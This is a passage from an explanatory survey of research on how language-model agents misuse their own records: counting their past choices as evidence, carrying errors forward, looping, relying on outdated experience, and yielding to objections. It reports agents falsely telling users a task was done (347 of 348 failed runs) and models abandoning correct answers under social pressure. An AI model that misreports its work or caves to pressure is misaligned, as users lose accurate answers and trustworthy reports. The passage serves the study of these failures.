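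That is the same amount of evidence as the lost reading gave, and the later agent may count it only once. If the reading is still in the log, the choice adds no evidence, because an agent that follows its readings would have chosen A after that reading whichever server was faster. Five later entries of "kept A" also add none, unless they were based on new information.

The later agent can weigh earlier choices correctly only if the record shows the evidence behind each one. Suppose the earlier agent took three readings and chose the majority answer, a procedure that is right 78% of the time. If the record says only "A", the later agent should give A a probability of 0.78. If it knew that all three readings favoured A, the probability would be 0.93, and if it knew they had split two to one, only 0.70. An entry such as "A, three readings out of three" shows which case occurred. If a later choice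 added no evidence, the entry "Kept A, no new readings" shows the next agent that it shouldn't count the same readings again.

An earlier choice can also reflect longer reasoning or better tools. One call to the model may have spent a long time comparing the servers' error messages, in reasoning that the software has since deleted. Although that reasoning added no data about the servers, a later call that can't repeat it has some grounds to trust its conclusion. The agent may also have run a disk test that it no longer has permission to run.

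An agent should treat a person's entry differently from its own, because the person may have acted on information the agent lacks. If the administrator wrote "moved to B", for example, the reason may have been a phone call. A language model receives both kinds of entry as text, and Ortega and colleagues note that a standard sequence model has no built-in way to distinguish them. Labels showing who made each choice would at least give the model some basis for telling them apart.

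*Mnemonomics* (Baliga and Ely, 2011) applies the same reasoning to sunk costs, which are unrecoverable past expenses. An investor who remembers a project's value should finish it whenever that value exceeds the remaining cost, regardless of past spending. But the investor may have forgotten the value and remember only the spending.

Suppose a project is worth either 50 or 100, with equal chances, and the investor knows which at the start. Starting costs 60 and finishing should cost another 20, so the investor starts only if the project is worth 100. Later the cost of finishing rises to 80, and by then the investor has forgotten the value. The investor can infer from the 60 already spent that the project is worth 100, so finishing is still worthwhile. If starting had cost only 10, the investor would have started either way and could infer nothing about the value from the spending. The best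 estimate would then be 75, which is less than the 80 needed to finish, so the investor should stop.

The hours spent tuning server A don't count as a cost, but they may be a sign that someone once had good reason to expect a lot from A. They may also be a bad sign, because Baliga and Ely show that when high early costs tend to go with high later costs, heavy spending can be a reason to give up. In their experiment, participants who had to rely on memory were roughly 20% to 30% more likely to finish a project that had been expensive to start. Participants who could see all the figures showed the opposite tendency, although they should have ignored the starting cost, so the theory explains only part of what people did.

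In Hirshleifer and Welch's model, forgetful firms that stick with their past choices are also making their best response to memory loss. An agent with good notes therefore has less reason to defer to its past choices than one with poor notes.

### A belief should not move predictably

Probability theory offers a way to detect miscounted evidence even when nobody knows the right answer. A rational agent cannot predict the direction in which its belief will next change, where its belief is the probability it gives to some statement. If it expects the next readings to make it surer of A, it already has grounds to be surer now. Formally, if π(t) is the belief at time t,

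E[π(t+1) | π(0), …, π(t)] = π(t)

so the average of the possible next beliefs, weighted by how likely they are, equals the present one. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale.

Suppose an agent believes A with probability 0.70 and is waiting for another reading that is 70% accurate. The reading will favour A with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 and raise the belief to 0.84. Otherwise the belief will drop to 0.50. The average of the two, weighted by probability, is 0.70, which equals the agent's current belief, as it should.

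The rule concerns the average change, so a rise can be more likely than a fall. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, describe a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first. Each day without a gaffe raises his chances a little, but a gaffe would cut them to zero. Weighted by their probabilities, the possible rise and fall cancel out.

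The agent that counts its own choices as evidence fails the test, because at a confidence of 0.70 it can predict that rereading the log will raise its confidence to 0.84. An agent that swings between 0.70 and 0.30 at every check also fails, because it can predict its next value. An agent that relies only on its latest reading fails too. At 0.70, it has a 58% chance of staying there and a 42% chance of dropping to 0.30, so its expected confidence after the next reading is 0.53, below its current 0.70.

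The test applies to beliefs about a fixed question, but actions can change predictably without any fault. For example, an agent can move its visitors to B every night while A runs a backup without changing its beliefs about the backup.

Augenblick and Rabin turn the rule into a measurement. They define movement as the sum of squared changes in a belief π, and uncertainty as π(1 − π), which is largest at 0.5 and zero when the agent is certain. For a rational agent, movement on average equals the fall in uncertainty. Six swings between 0.70 and 0.30 produce a movement of 0.96 and no fall in uncertainty, so the agent keeps changing its mind without learning anything. The self-reinforcing agent that climbs from 0.70 to 0.93 has the opposite problem, because its uncertainty falls by 0.14 with a movement of only 0.03.

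In a single log, oscillation is much easier to detect than entrenchment. Augenblick and Rabin show that for a belief that starts at 0.5, rational updating produces a total movement above about 2.07 at most 5% of the time. An agent that goes to 0.70 and then swings back and forth passes that limit on its thirteenth swing, a little over two hours into the website's day. A rational observer of the quiet politician also reaches certainty in tiny steps, so there is no similar limit for too little movement, and detecting entrenchment takes many runs.

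The test also misses the delusion about the boxes at first. The model picks a box at random and then becomes certain of it, so nobody could have predicted which way its belief would change. The error shows up only when the model opens the box and finds a frog half the time.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applied the rule to six language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models reasoned step by step about forecasts, contested opinions and whether a conference would accept a paper. A second model estimated the belief expressed at each step, and the researchers checked whether the starting belief predicted the change. It did in 51 of 54 set-ups, and the change tended to entrench the starting belief. The average score on contested opinions was about 0.10, so a model starting at 0.8 rose by 0.06 more per step than one starting at 0.2. The average for forecasts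 was about 0.04, where higher scores went with less accurate predictions.

Newer models showed the opposite error when new data kept arriving. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose laboratory experiments in up to ten rounds, with results taken from existing data. All five changed their beliefs too much in response to new results. Errors in measuring beliefs can make even a rational agent seem to overreact, so the researchers corrected for this. Such errors would have made entrenchment harder to see in He and colleagues' study, so they can't explain its result. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the most likely reason for their opposite findings is that He and colleagues' models were only thinking and received no new evidence.

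Akke and colleagues also found that the models chose experiments very similar to those already in their history, even when their stated aim was to explore. The researchers then removed the history from the prompt and let the models use the data only through a statistical tool. The choices became more varied, with no clear change in performance. Since the history contained both the models' past choices and the results, the experiment can't show which of the two had made the choices less varied.

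*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of a model's own output by having small models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with their earlier answers in view. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. On a test of common sense, the settled probabilities gave 50% accuracy, compared with 78% when the model answered once in the normal way. The unusual instructions may account for some of that loss. Accuracy returned to 78% when the prompt already contained five answers that the model had given independently.

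## Why do mistakes in an agent's record lead to more mistakes?

A language model learns from the examples in its prompt, which include its own earlier replies. If many of those replies are wrong, the model is more likely to get the next one wrong. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call this self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Letting models reason before they answered removed the effect in their experiment, but later studies found that a failed attempt in the record can still mislead a model that reasons. A record that was correct when the agent wrote it can also cause mistakes if the world has changed since then.

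### A hundred small additions

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning and no outside knowledge. The prompt lists 100 common five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. At every turn the model receives a word, adds its value to a running total and replies with the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57.

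All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But when the models had to answer without reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen and Gemma models, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

That alone doesn't show self-conditioning, because small error rates add up. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of completing n steps without a mistake is pⁿ. This falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, or about 69 for p = 0.99 and 14 for p = 0.95. The researchers therefore also scored each turn separately, so that an earlier mistake did not by itself count against later turns. Accuracy per turn still fell as the task went on.

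An agent's accuracy could decline because its record gets longer or because the record contains errors. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with ones in the same format and varied the share that had wrong totals. Even with an error-free record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the first turn, which must be due to length. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of errors rose, and since the length was the same, the errors must have caused the additional decline.

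Larger models lost much less accuracy as the number of turns grew. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, had almost perfect accuracy at turn 100 when the record was free of errors. But their accuracy also dropped as the share of errors in the record rose, and this self-conditioning grew stronger with model size.

The researchers looked for the same pattern in more realistic tasks by reading another team's notes on failed agent runs. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in 48% of failures on ALFWorld (household chores in a text-based world), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 20% on GAIA (questions that need research with tools). This evidence is much weaker because nobody manipulated the records in those runs, so an agent may have failed repeatedly just because it didn't know how to do the task.

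### The record as a set of examples

A model trained to continue text has to infer what kind of text it is continuing. If a page of sums is full of mistakes, the next sum is probably wrong too, so a good predictor of text should predict another mistake. Just as the model in the previous section treated its own choice as evidence about the world, the model here treats its own replies as evidence of how well the text's author does the task.

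The same ability lets a model learn a new task from a few good examples in its prompt. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models still self-condition because they are better at learning from examples, including bad ones. They also found a clear case of such imitation by accident. When they told Gemma3 models to reason step by step but left the reasoning out of the record, the models stopped reasoning after a few turns.

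Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, looked inside the models for signs of copying. They measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier piece of text influences the next one. When a model wrote the tenth word of a reply, for example, it gave extra weight to words near the tenth position in its earlier replies. As the record grew, the total weight on the model's own replies rose, while the weight on incoming messages stayed about the same.

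Attention weights can't prove that copying causes bad decisions, but Wan and colleagues also varied how much of the record an agent could see. The table gives average scores over eight tasks, including household chores, shopping and games.

| Model | Full record | Last six rounds | Record cleared periodically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
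| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

Putting a summary in place of the cleared part did not raise average scores further, so most of the gain probably came from removing the old replies. The three models were all small by current standards, and none reasoned before acting. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) reports that research agents similarly tended to reinforce their earlier choices, whether or not those were correct.

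The problem appeared before language-model agents, in imitation learning, where a program learns to act from recordings of an expert. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a driving program that can see a brake light on the dashboard. It may learn to brake when the light is on, although the light only shows that the driver is already braking. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen et al., 2020) found that programs with access to recent history learned to repeat their previous action. Experts seldom change actions from one moment to the next, so repeating the last action predicts the recordings well but fails when a change is needed. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang et al., 2023) describes a related fault. Models that began with a wrong answer then made false claims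 to support it, though they could often recognize those claims as false when asked about them separately.

### What thinking fixes

Sinha and colleagues repeated their test on Qwen3 models with thinking switched on. In this mode, a model reasons at length before each reply, and the software deletes the reasoning before the next turn. This time, accuracy at turn 100 was about the same regardless of the share of errors in the record, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

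The researchers offer two explanations. Thinking models are trained with rewards for correct answers, which may weaken their tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. Deleting old reasoning may also help a model start each turn fresh. The models' reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers, so they may have added up all the words again. Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step with the old reasoning still in the record continued to self-condition. That comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, because the models differed in both their training and what their records contained.

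Other remedies were less reliable. Gemma3-12B stayed accurate for longer when it could see only its most recent turns, and seeing fewer turns worked better. This suits a running sum, where the only earlier result the model needs is the last total. Instructions to recheck the previous total at every turn helped Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text soon filled their context window, the limit on how much a model can read at once, and accuracy collapsed. The thinking Qwen3 models hardly benefited and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while rechecking. Majority voting among several replies also helped little, perhaps because every reply was based on the same flawed record.

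Thinking protects a model much less when the record contains a complete but wrong solution. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems along with one or two failed attempts by strong open models. The prompt included an instruction to check each attempt before writing a new solution. These are some of the results for 13 problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, with 16 tries per problem.

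| Model | Correct with no failed attempt in view | With one | With two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

The strongest models lost only a few points, and some of that loss may be chance because there were so few problems. The open models lost far more, and most of them still did much worse when the prompt stated that the attempt was wrong. In a puzzle where players combine four numbers to make 24, solutions written with the failed attempt in context were also closer to it in structure than solutions written without it. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy fell, but voting among independent answers improved it.

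Both studies tested Qwen3 models, so the difference in results probably comes from the tasks. In the running-sum task, a model could ignore its old answers because the prompt still contained every word and value. Cheng and colleagues told their models to study a plausible wrong argument about a problem that many of the models could barely solve. If so, the website's agent is safer rereading its measurements than an old explanation of why server A is faster.

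Cheng and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start from scratch whenever it judged an attempt to be wrong. When one failed attempt was in view, this training raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 problems from 17.5% to 40.6%, short of the 51.9% it reached with no failed attempt in view. On three other competitions, the gain was only 2 to 7 points. The training also made the model worse at using correct attempts, so reducing one error again increased the opposite one.

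The effect grows when mistakes are repeated. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) inserted wrong answers into conversations as if the model had given them. As the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five, performance fell further, by more than 14%. In such conversations, small models trained on problems with planted mistakes scored 43% to 60% higher than models given the same training without the mistakes.

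A long record can also shorten a model's reasoning and make the model less likely to check its work. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found both effects when the prompt contained extra text. Inserting a sentence that told the model to recheck everything improved accuracy, but it helped more without the extra text.

### Carrying an error forward

One wrong entry can make all the later ones wrong, even if the model gets no worse at the task. For example, if the website's agent numbers its checks and skips a number, every later number will be wrong, even though the agent adds one correctly each time.

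*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) studied this using Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, on a 400-step ledger task. At each step, the model numbered a new record and added two figures from it. If the record's code had appeared earlier, the model had to report a duplicate instead of the sum. The model's own replies stayed in its context throughout.

The model made no numbering errors in 20 runs totaling 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the record by 10 around step 100, and in all 20 runs the model was still counting from the wrong number about 20 steps later. When a reminder of the true count came before each later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

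This differs from self-conditioning, because the planted error did not lead to new ones. Scoring each step separately would count the later additions as correct. The remedies also differ, since a model that adds correctly needs only the right starting number.

The model got worse at recognizing duplicates, with the chance of a first error at any given step rising from about 0.2% before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. Earlier mistakes were probably not the main reason. For codes that had appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed no more duplicates late in the run than at the start. The late errors came mainly from codes last seen 150 or 300 steps before, and from new codes that the model wrongly reported as duplicates.

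Adding text to help with one part of the job could damage another. A list of the codes seen so far roughly halved the rate of duplicate errors but caused numbering errors in all 20 runs. A block of irrelevant text had the same effect on the numbering. In a follow-up test with the irrelevant text, a reminder of the true count before each message prevented these errors. The reminder came from a program that always had the right number, and a working agent would need a reliable way to calculate it.

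### Repeating the same action

Forgetting can also cause looping, which may look like an extreme form of copying. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) define a loop as repeating an earlier tool call exactly and getting the same result. They tested Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, a set of tasks that take many tool calls. The model looped in 29.0% of runs when it could see its full history, and in 57.3% when summaries replaced the older parts.

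To find out why agents repeat calls, researchers deleted the latest call and its result from 300 histories and asked the model for its next action. It repeated the deleted call 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the call was still in the prompt. An agent that has no record of checking a server may reasonably check it again. But in a quarter of the runs with summaries, the model repeated a call that its prompt still contained word for word, so missing records can't explain every loop.

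Shortening the record does not always help. It helped Wan and colleagues' agents, but when Chen and colleagues simply cut off the older history, Qwen3-8B looped in 65.3% of runs. It succeeded in 18.0% of runs, compared with 31.7% with the full history. Chen and colleagues' tasks probably require an agent to remember more of what it has done.

Runs with loops fail more often. With summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its looping runs and 12% of the others. Difficult tasks could cause both the loops and the failures, so Chen and colleagues' training experiment is more informative. They trained models using each repeated action as a bad example and the first action that broke the loop as a good one. The share of Qwen3-8B's runs with loops fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but its success rate only rose from 25.1% to 25.9%, so most of its loops were probably a symptom of being stuck. Qwen3-32B improved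 more. Its share of runs with loops fell from 38.5% to 12.9%, and its success rate rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

*TIDE* (2026) uses a stricter definition of a loop, which requires an agent to return to an earlier situation and then immediately repeat the same cycle. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro spent at most 0.2% of their actions on such loops in any of five environments. Qwen3-4B spent 32.0% in FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling into holes. Thinking doesn't reliably prevent loops in small models. The thinking version of Qwen3-4B looped less in FrozenLake (9.8%) but more in Sudoku, where the share rose from 22.5% to 34.3%.

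Loops seem to develop gradually. In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues tracked the entropy of agents' actions. Entropy is high when many actions have a reasonable chance of being chosen and low when one is nearly certain. In runs that ended in a loop, entropy began to fall tens to hundreds of turns before the agent started repeating itself. A program can detect the fall by comparing an agent's recent turns with turns from runs that didn't loop.

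Duan and colleagues tried two ways to reduce loops. Adjusting the temperature to make actions more varied reduced the loop rate from 13.7% to 8.2% for Qwen3-Coder-30B and from 26.7% to 22.9% for a smaller model, Klear-8B. Summarizing the record reduced the rates to 9.6% and 24.5%. In Chen and colleagues' study, however, summaries made loops more common. Timing may explain the difference, since a summary can remove a repetitive stretch from the record, but a routine one can also remove facts the agent still needs.

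### Records that were right when written

An agent can also go wrong by relying on entries that are no longer true. In *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), agents chose among four actions in invented cases from fields such as finance and cybersecurity. A hidden rule determined the best action, and agents could learn the rule by trying test cases. Partway through, the rule changed without notice. The six models that had been scoring above chance immediately lost an average of 26.9 points out of 100. By the end, they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level.

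Agents described the rule in the same way before and after the change in 36.3% of the runs that the researchers could compare. For GPT-6 Luna, the figure was 65.6%. These percentages measure how agents described the rule, not how often their decisions followed the old one. The agents could not have been copying their old decisions, because the software had removed those from the record and left only scores and test results.

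Many agents didn't retest the old rule. After the change, GPT-6 Luna repeated fewer than one of its earlier tests per run on average. Gemini 3.8 Flash repeated about ten and was the best at identifying what had changed. But forcing agents to run more tests did not raise their scores, so which tests they choose probably matters more than how many they run.

*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) measured persistence in actions by counting calls to commands that a change had made invalid. Gemini 3.5 Flash made 0.93 such calls per task, Claude Sonnet 5 made 2.33 and Qwen 3.6 27B made 3.67. An agent may discover the change through its first invalid call, so only later ones are clearly a fault. Lasting memory reduced the average to 0.44 for Gemini and 2.05 for Qwen, but raised it from 2.38 to 2.76 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

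*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin et al., 2026) provides the clearest evidence that agents copy outdated actions. Six models completed a task, such as scheduling a meeting, and then received a similar one. In some runs, the service changed one detail between the two tasks, such as renaming the calendar's participant field from "attendees" to "guests". If an agent used the old name, the service accepted the request but saved a meeting with no participants.

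Agents new to the task succeeded at least 88% of the time when the documentation was complete. Agents with outdated experience succeeded only 26% to 49% of the time, depending on the kind of change. The 49% was for cases where the new name was already in their prompt. In 347 of 348 failed runs, the agent told the user the task was done.

Sometimes the documentation left out a fact that the agent needed, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest. In those cases, new agents succeeded 63% of the time. Agents with experience succeeded 100% of the time if that experience was still valid, but 23% of the time if a change to the service had made it outdated.

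Past success had made the agents stop checking the documentation. At most 6% of experienced agents looked at it before acting, whereas new agents did so in 70% to 100% of runs when they needed information from it. With complete documentation, more experience lowered the success rate after a change, from 46% for agents that had done one earlier task to 26% for those that had done ten.

A notice that the service had changed raised success only from 46% to 50%. An instruction to read the documentation raised it to 99% when placed in the same message as the request, but lowered it to 29% when placed in the general instructions at the start. This instruction barely helped when the documentation lacked the answer. Telling agents to check the saved result worked in both cases, with 91% success when the documentation was complete and 69% when it wasn't, but it more than doubled the number of model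 calls.

Agents can also copy good habits from a record. Xu and colleagues wrote a history in which the agent checked the saved result after the earlier task, and used it to replace the agents' own history. The share of agents that checked their result after the change rose from 30% to 84%, and success rose from 46% to 88%. The agents were still imitating an outdated record, but it now included a step that exposed the mistake.

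## Why do models defend an answer and then drop it when challenged?

A language model that can see its own earlier answer becomes more confident in it, even without new information. If someone then disagrees, the model tends to give the objection more weight than it deserves. The balance between these two errors varies by model. In the main experiment on this question, one model stayed slightly too sure of its answer after an objection, while another switched more than 80% of the time.

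### An adviser with a stated accuracy

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. In a second turn, they told the model that another language model had answered the same question, and gave that adviser's accuracy, from 50% (chance) to 100%. The adviser agreed or disagreed with the model's first answer, or the researchers replaced its advice with "xx". The model then gave its final answer. The researchers made up the adviser, so they could pair any advice with any accuracy.

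In half of the conditions, the researchers also replaced the model's first answer with "xx". This erased the answer from the model's memory, which would be impossible with a human participant. They still knew how confident the model had been because they had recorded the probabilities it gave to the two options.

Most of the analysis concerns Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. It changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when that answer was hidden from it and in 13.1% when the answer was visible. With its answer visible and no advice, it never changed its answer. When the adviser disagreed, it changed its answer in 85.0% of trials with the answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when they could see them.

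Seeing its earlier answer also raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the model saw neither its answer nor any advice, its confidence stayed the same on average, so being asked a second time can't by itself explain the rise.

### How far should an objection move a model?

Kumaran and colleagues compared the models with an ideal observer that follows Bayes' rule. Suppose a model gives its first answer, A, a probability of p, and an adviser with accuracy q picks B. The new probability of A should be

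P(A | adviser picks B) = p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

For p = 0.75 and q = 0.70, the numerator is 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.225, and the other term in the denominator is 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175. The result is 0.225 / 0.400 = 0.5625, so the model should become much less sure but keep its answer.

If the same adviser had agreed, the probability would have risen to 0.875. An ideal observer in this position therefore moves further after disagreement (down 0.19) than after agreement (up 0.125). Reacting more strongly to disagreement isn't necessarily a fault, so a model's reactions need to be compared with the ideal observer's.

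When Gemma 3 12B couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, on average. For supporting advice, the ratio was only 1.095. In the example, making the correct drop of 0.19 2.58 times as large turns it into 0.48. That leaves A with a probability of 0.27, so the model switches to B.

The formula implies that a model should keep an answer whenever p is greater than q. Against an adviser who is right 60% of the time, for example, it should keep any answer in which its confidence is above 60%. But Gemma's confidence had to reach 92% before it kept a hidden answer at least half of the time. The threshold was 96% against a 70% adviser, and 77% even against an adviser who was right 50% of the time and whose advice was therefore worthless.

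### Steady until someone objects

When Gemma can see its first answer, the two errors push its confidence in opposite directions, so it can end up near the right level. In the example, seeing the answer would raise its confidence from 0.75 to about 0.96. After subtracting this boost, Kumaran and colleagues estimate that opposing advice still moved Gemma's confidence twice as far as it should have. Twice the ideal drop is 0.375, which would bring confidence down to about 0.585, close to the correct 0.5625.

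The table gives the average gap between each model's final confidence in its first answer and the ideal. A positive number means the model was too confident.

| What the model could see | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own answer, no advice | +0.21 | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Opposing advice only | −0.30 | −0.34 | −0.31 |
| Its own answer and opposing advice | +0.09 | +0.01 | −0.25 |

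GPT-4o best fits the pattern of keeping an answer until challenged and then changing it too readily. When it could see its earlier answer, it changed that answer 0.7% of the time without advice and 83.8% of the time when the adviser disagreed. Seeing the answer made it only slightly less likely to change after disagreement, since the rate was 87.9% when the answer was hidden.

A model like this could oscillate if people objected to each answer in turn. Suppose the website's agent assigns a probability of 0.75 to server A being faster. Several administrators then comment one after another, each independently right 70% of the time. The table compares an ideal observer with an agent whose updates are all 2.58 times too large.

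| Event | Ideal probability of A | Probability for the overreacting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| First administrator prefers B | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Second administrator prefers A | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Third administrator prefers B | 0.56 | 0.29 |

The ideal observer keeps the visitors on A throughout, while the overreacting agent moves them three times. This result is inferred from the measured ratio, because the models Kumaran and colleagues tested faced only one objection per question.

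A later result makes the inference more plausible. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) examined cases in which pressure made models abandon a correct answer. On average, they had given that answer a probability of 0.90 and the wrong one 0.06. After the switch, they gave the wrong answer 0.92. A model may therefore look as sure of its new answer as it was of the old one, so a user may not be able to tell from its confidence that it has switched.

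### From one objection to eight

The best-known early test was the FlipFlop experiment in *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023). Ten models answered classification questions and then faced a challenge such as "Are you sure?". They changed their answers 46% of the time, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points. The wording of the challenge made a large difference, with models changing 23.5% of answers after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 57.3% after "I don't think so, are you sure?".

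Every model changed wrong answers more often than right ones, so the models showed some ability to tell the two apart. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. But because 88% of its initial answers were right, it lost about 9 correct answers per 100 questions and could have gained at most 3 or 4.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Firm or Fickle?*, extended the test to eight rounds of objections, including insults, appeals to expertise and false claims that most people disagree. They score each conversation with a measure called position-weighted consistency:

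score = s₀ + s₁γ + s₂γ² + … + s₈γ⁸

Here s₀ is 1 if the first answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, s₁ scores the answer after the first objection in the same way, and so on. The factor γ is below one half, so being right in any one round counts for more than being right in all the later rounds together. GPT-4o had the highest average score of six models, at 1.69, and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest, at 1.25. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most correct first answers but came fourth on this score, at 1.51.

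The measure gives higher scores to models that hold out early, but it is a poor guide to oscillation. With γ = 0.4, a model that starts with a right answer and then alternates between wrong and right in every round scores 1.19. A model that also starts right, is wrong for the next two rounds, and is right for the remaining six scores only 1.11, though most people would call it more consistent.

In a follow-up, *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) put eight objections in random order to nine models that reason before they answer. Eight of the nine were more consistent than GPT-4o. When their first answers were correct, GPT-5.1 was right in 98.9% of later rounds and GPT-5.2 in 96.3%. Claude 4.5 was the exception, at 86.3%, although its first answers were the most accurate.

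The models in this study also went back and forth within single conversations. Claude 4.5 switched between right and wrong answers at least three times in 94 of the 664 conversations that it began correctly (14%). DeepSeek R1 did so in 59 of 643 (9%) and GPT-5.1 in 5 of 578 (1%). In another 46 conversations, Claude dropped the right answer, returned to it and dropped it again.

The objections could have had much the same effect as ones that strictly alternate between two answers, because six of the eight name no alternative. An objection like "I don't agree with you. Think again." challenges whatever the model said last, right or wrong, so a model that yields each time will go back and forth.

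Li and colleagues blame the oscillation on "reasoning fatigue", a decline in reasoning quality over a long conversation. Their evidence is that Claude's 94 cases of fatigue match its 94 oscillating conversations. But they identify fatigue partly by looking for oscillation, and the two counts are identical for all nine models, so the match can't show that one causes the other.

In the earlier study, *Firm or Fickle?*, showing a model how confident it had been in each earlier answer helped: average accuracy over the eight rounds was 74.8% with the scores and 71.3% without them. Showing the scores didn't help the reasoning models, whose confidence was around 93% whether they were right or wrong. For GPT-5.1, random numbers worked slightly better than the real scores.

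### Argument or pressure?

An objection can contain an argument, signal that someone is unhappy, or do both. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the social signal and keep the argument. They had models write arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions in a fresh session. Whenever a model answered correctly, they showed it one of those arguments without saying that anyone disagreed.

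The seven models still gave up between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama-3.1-8B) of their correct answers. GPT-5.1 gave up 23.4%. On average, ten-sentence arguments were hardly more effective than one-sentence arguments. The researchers had switched reasoning off, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in normal use.

When the prompt also said that the model had written the argument in an earlier session, all seven models dropped their answers more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's rate rose to 30.4%. A model's trust in its own output can therefore lead it to abandon its current answer as well as defend it. An agent that finds an old argument for server B in its record may give it extra weight just because the record attributes it to the agent.

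Pressure seems to matter too, because models sometimes give in even when their reasoning still supports the right answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, compared models' written reasoning with their final answers. With thinking on, the reasoning still supported the correct answer in about half of the cases where the model switched to a wrong one. With thinking off, the figure was 11% to 15%. Someone who read only the answers would conclude that the objection had persuaded the model.

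Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may make models too deferential. They doubt that this is the whole explanation, because a deferential model should overvalue agreement as well as disagreement, and Gemma hardly overvalued agreement. That argument seems weak, since training could easily reward a model for giving way to an unhappy user without changing how it treats a satisfied one. Training can also reduce the habit. Laban and colleagues cut a small model's loss of accuracy by 60% by training it on artificial conversations that included challenges.

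### When opposition makes a model more confident

Opposition can make a model more confident when the model has a side to defend. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) held 60 debates on policy questions among ten models. Each debate had three rounds, and each model privately estimated its chance of winning after each of its speeches. The average estimate rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% after the last.

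A single debater may have good reason to grow more confident, but the two sides can't both be likely to win. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended up giving themselves at least a 75% chance of winning. When models debated copies of themselves, their average confidence still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. Even when the prompt stated that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, average confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

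Unlike Kumaran and colleagues' models, these models had to argue for a position, and each new speech added to the case for it in their own record. They also stated their confidence right after each speech, before seeing the opponent's speech from the same round, so their latest argument was always unanswered. Either difference could explain why opposition raised their confidence, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

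Models can also become entrenched with no opponent at all, as He and colleagues found with their Martingale Score. The score is the slope β₁ of a straight line fitted to changes in belief:

Δb = β₁b + β₀ + error

Here b is the initial belief and Δb is the change in it. A rational model should score zero on average, and a positive score indicates entrenchment.

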